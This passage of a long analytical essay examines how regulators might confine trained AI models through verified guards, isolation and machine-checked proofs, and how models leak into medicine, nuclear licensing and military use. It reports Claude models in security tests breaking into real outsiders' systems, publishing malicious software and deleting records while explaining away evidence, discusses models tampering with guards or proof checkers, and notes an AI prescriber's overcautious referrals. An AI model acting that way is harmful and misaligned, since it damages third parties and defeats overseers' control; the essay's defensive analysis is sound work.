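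Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress. Ivanov gives an extreme example of manipulation in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur.

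Comparing companies is difficult even if nobody cheats. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A word with a total loss of 1.2 scores 1.2 per token if a model reads it as one token, but only 0.6 if it reads it as two. Regulators could correct for this by measuring loss per character on the same text, but they have no such correction for reinforcement learning.

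Ivanov estimated how much a limit would slow progress. Using data from 19 open-weight reasoning models, Ivanov fitted a line that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall. These figures suggest that a limit would cut the pace of progress by about half at most. The true effect could well be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

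This makes perplexity a plausible tool for slowing development, which is how Pachocki wants to use it. But it is a poor test of which tier a system belongs in, because a model can become much more capable without any change in perplexity.

### Whether other measures would do better

Time horizons include the effects of reinforcement learning, but they have errors of their own. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at twelve hours might therefore have a true horizon of about five. If a law required formal verification for any model with a horizon above eight hours, the model's maker would use this uncertainty to challenge the requirement in court.

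This error would lead the regulator to apply the rule to a company's models only a few months early or late, because at one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress. The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. If Naam's horizon, which is 41 times shorter, is the right one, the gap is about nineteen months of progress at the same rate, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

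Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they are harder for outsiders to check. When METR examined this speedup at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help competitors. A regulator with legal powers could demand to see the details, but a company challenging a rival's classification could not.

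Better measurement would settle borderline cases, but the leading models of late 2026 are no longer borderline under the institute's criteria. To keep them in use, a regulator would have to relax the requirement for proof or find something else to prove. The institute asks for proof about a system, which can include more than the model. If engineers enclosed an unproved model in verified parts that limited what it could do, they might be able to prove enough about the whole system.

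## Combining trained models with verified parts in one system

Engineers already put parts they cannot verify inside systems that have to be safe. After major surgery, some patients control their own morphine by pressing a button on an infusion pump. Engineers cannot verify how a patient will behave, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives this example and another from aviation, in which flight guidance software too complex to certify above level C sends steering commands to a level A autopilot.

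A trained model could take the place of the patient or the guidance software in two ways. A run-time guard can check the model's outputs while the system operates, or the model can write ordinary software along with a proof, which a small program can check before anyone installs the software.

### How a run-time guard works

Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* described the general design of such guards. Crenshaw (2008) explains this design, called the "Simplex architecture", as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

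Sha gives the example of engineers who have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove the same of a much faster one. They can still use the fast program if they run it in a separate compartment and add a small verified component. This component lets the fast program rearrange the items on a list but not alter, add or delete any. It then checks that the result is in order. For a list of 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while the slow program might need 499,500 to sort them. If the fast program's answer is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The combined system therefore always gives a correct answer, no matter what does the fast sorting, which Sha points out could even be a person.

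With physical processes, there is often no quick way to tell whether a command is correct, so Simplex checks only whether the system could still recover after carrying it out. A high-performance controller, which may be a trained model, proposes commands. A simple verified controller can keep the system safe but does the job less well. A monitor measures the system's state, and a switching rule determines which controller is in control at each step.

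Let S be the set of safe states. Let R, the recoverable region, be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system in S from then on. If the system is in state x and the high-performance controller proposes command u, the state at the next check will be f(x, u, w), where w stands for disturbances such as a change in demand. Engineers have to decide on a set W of disturbances to allow for. The switching rule accepts u only if

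f(x, u, w) ∈ R for every w in W,

and if the system also stays in S until the next check. Otherwise the simple controller takes over until the other one proposes something acceptable.

If the system starts in R, this rule keeps it safe indefinitely. After an accepted command, the system is in R at the next check. After a rejected one, the simple controller takes over from a state in R, so by definition it can keep the system safe. Every state the system then passes through is also recoverable, because the simple controller can keep it safe by continuing to run. The argument doesn't depend on how the high-performance controller chose u, so it holds even if the model is broken or its commands are chosen to cause a blackout.

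### A guard for one power line

Suppose a trained model in the grid company's control room plans the flow on a line that trips at 1,000 megawatts. Demand can push the flow above the plan by at most 30 megawatts per minute, and the guard checks once a minute. The simple controller can order a power station to reduce its output, but the order has no effect for two minutes. After that, the controller can cut the flow at least as fast as demand can raise it.

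The flow could rise by 60 megawatts during those two minutes, so the line is recoverable only up to 940 megawatts. The flow could also rise by 30 megawatts before the next check, so the guard must reject any plan that would put more than 910 megawatts on the line. The table shows what would happen if the company replaced the power station with a battery that responds in 15 seconds, and then also checked more often.

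| Time for the simple controller to take effect | Time between checks | Recoverable up to | Highest flow the model may plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 minute | 940 MW | 910 MW |
| 15 seconds | 1 minute | 992.5 MW | 962.5 MW |
| 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 992.5 MW | 985 MW |

At first the company gives up 9% of the line's capacity for safety. With the battery and faster checks, it gives up only 1.5%. The loss at issue in P2 therefore depends heavily on how good the backup is, and the company can reduce that loss without understanding the trained model any better.

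The guard doesn't guarantee that the model will save money. In the sorting example, the verified component checks everything people want from the answer, but the grid's guard checks only the load on the line. It would accept the model's plans even if they used the most expensive power stations every day. The company would see this in its accounts, though, and could retrain or remove the model, as in any low-stakes setting.

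Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software that Boeing developed for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable. The 777 is a precedent for this arrangement, but it does not show that the arrangement works with neural networks, because neither controller is a trained model and confidence in the older one comes largely from experience.

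Finding R is easy for one line because R depends on a single number, but a national grid has thousands of lines and generators that affect one another. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, use a mathematical function to mark out the region. The function must be positive in every unsafe state. If it starts at zero or less, it must also stay at zero or less while the simple controller is in charge. Every state where it is zero or less is therefore recoverable. At each step, the switching rule computes which states the system might reach in the next short period and switches to the simple controller if any of them might lie outside the region. The rule sometimes rejects a safe command, but it never accepts an unsafe one if the mathematical description of the system is right.

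Physical damage can make that description wrong. Suppose two parallel lines carry 600 megawatts each, which the guard accepts because both are below 910. If one line fails, the other must carry 1,200 and also trips. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that the original architecture may not work after a physical failure changes how the system behaves, and they propose a version that handles software and physical failures together. The grid company could cover this case by including the loss of either line in W. The two lines could then carry only 910 megawatts between them, half of what the guard allowed before.

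### Keeping the parts separate

All of this assumes that the trained model can't interfere with the guard. Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, the simple parts run on time, and they work correctly despite every fault the engineers have assumed possible.

If the model and the guard share a computer, the first two properties can fail. The model might overwrite the guard's memory, or use so much processor time that the guard misses its deadline. It might also have a network connection to the power stations that bypasses the guard. Engineers prevent these failures by partitioning, which means giving each part its own memory, devices and guaranteed processor time, with a single checked channel between them.

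The formal property they want is called non-interference. Let c be what the model sends through the checked channel, let a be everything else it does, and let o(c, a) be the resulting behaviour of the trusted parts. Non-interference requires that

o(c, a) = o(c, a′) for all c, a and a′.

The model can affect the trusted parts only through the channel, so the guard has to handle only c.

The University of Illinois paper *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes one way to build such a separation. A single processor runs two virtual machines, one for all the normal software and one for the few components essential to controlling the aircraft. Sha also suggests building the simple controller directly into a configurable chip, so that faults in the operating system can't affect it.

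Partitions on a shared processor rely on the software that enforces them. The best-known verified example is seL4, a kernel (the core part of an operating system, which controls access to memory and processor time). Ammann describes HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

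Deliberate interference is harder to rule out than random failure, because a capable model might search for a route that engineers could often ignore if only an unlikely coincidence would open it. A proof of non-interference covers everything the model could do within the engineers' description of the hardware, but that description may be incomplete. For example, on some memory chips a program can change data it has no permission to touch by reading neighbouring data very rapidly. Putting the guard on its own computer removes this route, and the extra computer would cost a control room very little.

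### Where a guard cannot help

The guard needs information about the system's state, and sometimes only a trained model can supply it. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, or 50 if the guard checks every half-second. If a neural network measures the distance to a pedestrian with an error of up to 5 metres, the guard can allow for this by requiring 55 metres. But if the network fails to detect the pedestrian at all, no margin is large enough. A network that misses one pedestrian in 100,000 limits the whole car to roughly that level of safety, however good the proof about the brakes.

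With a laser or radar that measures the distance to any solid object, the car would not need to recognise pedestrians, although it might brake for a plastic bag. The grid company is in a better position because ordinary meters measure the current on its lines. The weak point in its proof is the assumption that demand can rise by at most 30 megawatts a minute. The million car chargers considered earlier could add 3,000 megawatts at once, and the proof would then no longer apply to the grid.

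Simplex also needs a safe fallback. A breaker can open and a train can stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight, and switching off a national grid is the failure people want to prevent. In such cases the simple controller must be able to do the whole job, as the 747's control laws can. Without such a controller, R is empty and the guard can never accept a command. A surgical robot can safely stop halfway through an operation only if a surgeon can take over in time. A system that interprets missile warnings may have no safe fallback, because acting and waiting could both be catastrophic.

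Advice causes a different problem. The sorting example works because a few lines of code can define a sorted list. For a ten-year plan for new power stations, a guard could check the arithmetic and reject any plan whose capacity didn't exceed the forecast peak by a set margin, but it couldn't check whether the forecast was right. The company could use a second trained model to judge the plan. This might catch many mistakes, but the guard would then be a trained model that needs its own assurance.

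A guard therefore does less for P2 than it may seem to. Simplex requires a simple verified controller that can at least keep the system safe, so someone must already have an assurable design for a job like running the grid. Adding a trained model can make that job cheaper or improve how well it's done, but the assurance still has to come from the verified controller.

### Why a proof can have an untrusted author

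Trained models can also help to produce the verified parts. Nobody can be sure what the models will do, which is the reason for wanting verified parts, but a proof doesn't become less valid because an unreliable model wrote it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because a small program rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again, so it doesn't matter if the model produces nonsense.

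That program is the kernel of a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq. People write the statement they want to prove in the assistant's formal language. The author then supplies a proof, and the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. As with sorting, checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The check also happens before anyone uses the software, so engineers don't need a backup controller. If no valid proof arrives, they don't install the software.

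A smaller checker leaves people with less to take on trust. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026) compares two ways of verifying hardware for encryption. The first relied on two automatic solvers, Z3 and CVC5, each with hundreds of thousands of lines of code that nobody has formally verified, and it covered only one setting of a key parameter. The second proved the main results for every setting and relied only on Lean's kernel, although one case also depended on a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions.

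A capable model might tamper with the proof checker instead of finding a proof. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of how many open mathematical conjectures language models can prove, guarded against this. Its AI agents could run commands on their own copy of Lean, the proof checker, so in principle they could have altered the software, the library of known results or the statement they were asked to prove. Lean can also run arbitrary code while it processes a proof. The researchers therefore let only the text of the proof leave the agent's compartment. A clean copy of Lean compiled it in a second compartment. A separate tool then compared the result with a trusted copy of the statement and checked every step with a fresh kernel.

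Even then, one has to trust the kernel, the comparison tool and the isolation between the compartments. So AI-written proofs need separation just as a run-time guard does, but it is easier to provide because the AI writing the proof only has to hand over a text file, while a controller has to stay connected to the equipment.

This lets the grid company use a language model to write breaker software. The certifier could examine the specification and the proof and ignore the model, because a tool doesn't need to be scrutinised if its output is checked independently.

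### The falling cost of proofs

For decades the main objection to formal verification was the amount of work it took. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof of the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, about 23 for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines of code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests such libraries by feeding them huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes.

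Claude proved that each test program would finish normally on every input below 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing had shown this only for the inputs somebody had tried, and the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs, that Rocq's kernel checked them and that the work took a few weeks.

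*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that total 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. But a longer proof isn't necessarily a better one, and the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of Claude's proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. A sorting program that returned every list unchanged could also be proved not to crash. For a breaker, a proof of this kind would rule out one cause of failure but wouldn't show that the breaker opens when it should.

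The results also hold only for a simplified model of a computer. Claude worked on programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple set of instructions, and assumed a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report, notes that errors involving several threads, code loaded at run time or faulty hardware remain possible. The figure of 123 is not a success rate, because Claude failed on other targets and had to repair some libraries before it could prove anything about them.

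The failed proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading structured text files. In at least one case, Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. It proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard, which is closer to the kind of proof a breaker would need.

Other groups soon removed some of the limits. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a proof that covers the whole run of a Linux program on x86, a much more complicated processor design that most desktops and servers use. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues' *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had proved security properties of the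 code behind the messaging service Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the proofs cover a small test program for two-person conversations and leave out the rest of Signal's library.

Verification may even improve performance. Language models wrote all of Verified Garbage (2026), a cryptography library in low-level machine code that would normally be too intricate to review safely. Its developers can optimise the code as aggressively as they like, because a Lean proof must show that each version still computes the right answer. They also prove that the code's running time reveals nothing about the secret keys.

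All of this makes P2 much more plausible for jobs that ordinary software can do. If proofs take weeks instead of decades, a verified breaker or firewall may soon take little work to build. The gains don't automatically extend to jobs that nobody can specify, such as recognising pedestrians.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British programme Safeguarded AI set out to prove properties of neural networks as well. Its 2024 plan, by Dalrymple, used existing AI models in three ways. They would help experts write the world model and the specification. They would also search for proofs that a system's risk stays below a given bound, and a verified program would check the results. Engineers would then retrain a powerful model into a neural network that was easier to verify. The programme aimed for levels 7 to 9 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for verifiers.

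The plan divided the work into three strands. The first would build the modelling language and the proof checker. The second, on machine learning, would train a controller for some complex system and show, in simulation, that it had verified safety bounds and still outperformed controllers without them. The third would persuade an organisation to use such a system in real operations, perhaps to balance an electricity grid. Success would have been direct evidence for P2 in the jobs where it is most doubtful.

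The machine-learning strand never reached that point. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency stopped choosing a team for the strand's main phase shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple had come to think that the agency would more likely than not select no team, because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to the first strand, now called tooling.

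ARIA also changed the third strand, dropping a planned round of funding for physical applications and turning mainly to cybersecurity. According to the programme's website, the original aim was to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that events had proved this wrong.

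According to Ammann's thesis of May 2026, the £59 million programme now aims to build open-source tools before it ends in late 2027. These tools would let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together. One planned tool is a database that can reject any theorem that lacks a valid proof, so that agents can safely build on one another's results. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The connections in these systems used to run over dedicated wires and now often run over the internet.

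The thesis still allows neural networks to control physical systems. It proposes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as one system, which is essentially Simplex. It also proposes training networks to find "neural certificates", functions like the one that Yang and colleagues use to mark out the recoverable region. Finding such a function by hand may be hopeless for a whole grid, but if a trained model produces one, a small trusted program can check whether it has the required properties. One trained model could then help build the safeguard for another without anyone having to trust either model.

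ARIA's change of direction seems reasonable if general-purpose models do acquire these skills on their own. But it makes the programme less likely to test its original claim, that a controller with guarantees can outperform one without them. Its recent emphasis on cybersecurity will produce better evidence about ordinary software than about learned controllers. Ammann also acknowledges that the programme depends on how reliable and well aligned AI models turn out to be. Even with a checker that rejects false proofs, a model may not search hard for true ones.

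### What people still have to check

When AI writes the proofs, people have less to read, but what they read matters more. The 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. The kernel cannot check these lines, because they state what the proofs mean. At 100 lines an hour, one person could read them in about seven weeks of full-time work. Reading the proofs at the same speed would take more than thirty years.

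An agent can also draft the specification, as one did for Signal under human guidance, but a mistake in the specification does not make the proof fail. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software written by AI agents, names a correct proof of a wrong specification as the main remaining risk. It recommends that people compare the specification with the published standard the software should follow. Tests offer less protection than usual, because an agent that writes the code and the tests can build the same wrong assumption into both.

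The same paper lists assumptions behind its proofs. The proofs cover the source code, so a compiler fault could still introduce an error into the finished product. They also assume that the operating system supplies good random numbers, and they don't cover secrets that leak through timing. Anthropic's and Zellic's projects avoid the compiler problem by proving properties of the finished machine code, but their proofs depend instead on an accurate description of the processor.

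People can test some assumptions directly. In another part of the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that it matched a formal description of the language. The proof could not show whether the description matched real Python, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known special cases.

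Some of the remaining work isn't technical. Somebody has to decide whether one breaker failure in ten million faults is acceptable, and Ammann wants the people who bear such risks to have a say. The certifier also needs to know that a proof covers the software installed in the breaker, not an earlier version. Once the software is running, the company can keep checking the assumptions behind its guard. If the meters showed demand rising by 40 megawatts in one minute, the proof for the power line would no longer apply, and the staff would have to lower the 910-megawatt limit at least until they knew why.

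## How general-purpose models enter restricted uses

An engineer who wants to know why demand rose so fast might well ask a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot answers that a meter is faulty, and the engineer therefore leaves the limit at 910 megawatts. A trained model has then affected how the company runs the grid, although it is not connected to the guard or the breakers. This is leakage, and P3 holds only if regulators and operators can prevent it.

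Models can also reach a restricted use through the code and documents engineers write, through products a regulator has approved, or because a powerful customer insists on using them. In 2026 some models got into other organisations' computers without anyone intending it.

### Advice from a chatbot

A general-purpose model can enter a restricted use through advice, without being installed or approved. A person operating a certified system can describe the situation to a chatbot and act on its answer. The system's safety case stays the same, and its logs show only what the person did.

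The best evidence of how often people use general-purpose models for restricted work comes from doctors. Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners in early 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT's release. A fifth had used generative AI in their clinical work, and 28% of those users had asked it to suggest diagnoses, which no regulator had approved it to do. In 2025 the Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank, reported that 28% of about 2,100 GPs used AI tools at work, though many used them mainly for notes. Among political leaders, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. Figures for grid and reactor control rooms are scarce, so it is hard to say how often operators there consult these models.

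The advice seems to help on average. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2025), 92 doctors decided how to treat patients in written cases, and those who could consult GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional sources. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wrong advice by giving 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, they planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73%, against 85% for the others, even though they had taken a course on using AI.

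A hospital that cares about its average results could reasonably accept that tradeoff. The choice is harder for the operator of a restricted use, because people are most likely to want help in unusual situations, and a model's training data probably contains few similar cases.

The grid company can block chatbots on its control-room computers and keep phones out of the room, as many secure sites do. That would be difficult on a hospital ward and probably impossible in a prime minister's office. The guard doesn't fully solve the problem either. It would reject any schedule above 910 megawatts, whoever suggested it, but the engineer in this example is deciding whether that limit is still right.

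The company could stop leaving that decision to the engineer. If demand can rise by 40 megawatts a minute, the safe limit is 1,000 − 2 × 40 − 40 = 880 megawatts. The guard could apply the lower limit as soon as it measured a rise that fast, and restore the old limit only after technicians had tested the meter.

### Code and safety documents

The engineers who write the breakers' software may use a language model too. A machine-checked proof of the code can make the model's reliability irrelevant, but no program can check whether a safety analysis covers every hazard.

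Nuclear companies have begun to use models to draft licensing documents. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) describes several projects. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, is working with Microsoft to draft permit documents with OpenAI's models, and expects its engineers to review and refine the drafts. Microsoft calls licensing the biggest bottleneck for new nuclear projects. Atomic Canyon has similar projects with two US national laboratories, and the reactor maker Westinghouse has trained a model on its own nuclear data.

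In a paper for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf object that models make too many mistakes. They cite a test of short factual questions in which GPT-4o and a Claude model each scored below 50%. Those models date from 2024 and had to answer from memory, whereas a licensing tool can search the plant's documents, so the result is weak evidence of what such tools can do in late 2026. Small errors are still a worry, because a draft can read well but misstate a dose limit, and reviewers tend to trust computer output.

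Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that a licence application is meant to make the people responsible for a plant work out what could go wrong and how they would control it. If a model writes the application, they might submit a correct document without understanding the plant, however good the model is.

This seems the better argument, although it applies equally to a company that hires consultants. British regulators expect such a company to keep enough expertise of its own to judge the consultants' work. They could expect the same of a company that uses models, for instance by questioning the responsible engineers about the hazards without letting them consult the document.

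There is little evidence on how well engineers review such drafts. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a 2025 NASA report by Graydon and Lehman, who found no study that measured what it costs to produce safety arguments with language models or how automation affects the people who supervise it. Graydon and Lehman warn that automation changes a person's role and may set them up to fail. Their warning is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the drafts are worse.

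*Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, from the AI Now Institute, proposes a federal ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting. The US government seems to be moving toward using it instead. In remarks that the AI Now Institute republished, Khlaaf said presentation slides confirmed that the Energy Department's strategy was to use generative AI for nuclear licensing.

A complete ban would also rule out a safer use of the same models, in which engineers write the safety case first and a model then checks it for contradictions or missing hazards. The model can add to the engineers' list of hazards but can't remove anything from it. The main danger is that the engineers take less care because they expect the model to catch their mistakes.

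Comparing the two lists would also show roughly how many hazards both had missed. Suppose the engineers list 40 hazards, the model independently lists 50, and 32 appear on both lists. The model found 80% of the engineers' hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are about 50/0.8, or 62, in total. The two lists together contain 58, so about four are missing from both. The number missed is probably higher, because the engineers and the model are both likely to miss a hazard that is hard to notice.

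### Approved products and pilots

A company may also acquire a trained model unintentionally, when an update adds a language model to a certified product it has already bought. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that American defence contractors supply products that contain Claude or that they built with its help to varying degrees. Removing a model may be slow even when the customer is determined. When the US defence department decided in March 2026 to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, it allowed up to 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

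In principle, regulators can deal with this fairly easily. They can require suppliers to list every trained model in a product or used to develop it, and to seek approval again when the list changes. A supplier that wants to sell to hospitals or grid companies has a strong reason to comply.

What regulators should do is less clear when they let a model in deliberately, one step at a time. A 2024 Utah law lets a state office waive particular rules for companies testing AI. Under one such waiver, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines. The AI may not handle controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one.

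The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the pilot's three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon afterwards, and in the third, doctors check only a random sample. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards.

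Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and at least one of two doctors approved 97% of them. The AI referred the other 28% to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

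Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more renewals. That would reduce needless referrals, but unless the AI also got better at identifying renewals that doctors would reject, it would approve more of them.

In an early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The head of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, pointing out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal.

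The state also reassured the board that Doctronic's AI could not start new prescriptions, but less than six months later it approved another company's AI to start them. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists three new pilots, covering acne treatments, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) explains that the acne pilot has its own three stages of review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

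These are sensible places to begin. The acne AI can choose only from a short list of creams and similar treatments, so its mistakes should be mild, and a renewal lasts at most 90 days. But the stages are too short to reveal rare errors. If doctors found no serious error in Doctronic's first 1,250 patients, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 3/1,250, or about one in 400. At that rate, there could be as many as 240 serious errors in 100,000 patients. To show the rate is below one in 10,000, doctors would have to review 30,000 patients without finding a serious error.

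The danger is that each step will be used to justify the next, slightly riskier one. A regulator could prevent this by deciding in advance how low the error rate must be for each kind of drug and how many reviewed cases are needed to prove it. Public records should also show who made the prescribing decision, because in the later phases, according to Drug Topics (2026), Doctronic's AI will decide alone but the prescription will still name one of the company's doctors.

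### A customer that refuses limits

A supplier that wants to keep its model out of a dangerous use may be unable to. The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use the model for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these limits in an order as purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

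In autumn 2025 the department demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not safe for either use. The company believed the model was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's business, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He added that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop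 using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation Hegseth had made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it.

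Thayer (2026) supports the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product, the armed forces can't be sure what they will be able to do with it. Amodei also accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. People who favour reserving assurable designs for high-stakes uses can agree with both, because one company's terms of service are a poor way to set limits for a whole society. They bind only that company's customers, who can go elsewhere.

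If Congress had reserved lethal autonomous weapons for assurable designs, "all lawful uses" would not have included putting Claude in charge of one. But the government would have had to enforce that law against its own armed forces, largely in secret.

Anthropic could in theory have built a technical lock into Claude, but that would have given the company the kind of hidden control over deployed systems that the department's original risk assessment wrongly assumed it had. A lock inside the weapon seems more promising. The firing circuit could accept commands only from certified components, and inspectors with security clearance could check it, whatever models the department used elsewhere. Such a lock would not prevent mass surveillance, which needs no special equipment, or stop a model from recommending targets to an officer who always approves them.

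### Agents that enter other systems

In advice, drafting, product updates and military contracts, someone decides to use a model. During security tests in 2026, models also entered outsiders' computers, where no one had chosen to use them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four such incidents. In each, testers asked a Claude model to find a secret on a fictional organisation's computer and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

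| Model | What happened to outsiders | What the model made of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Fifteen systems installed a malicious software package that it had published, and it got into a security company's database | It kept stating that the internet was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target |
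| An internal research model | It got into accounts that had nothing to do with the test | It wrongly concluded that the internet was a copy, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outsiders' systems | It had been unable to abort the task |

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these incidents and no goal beyond the exercise. It attributes them to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that would have required them to stop. These causes are less sinister than a hidden objective, but the harm to a company that has lost its records is much the same.

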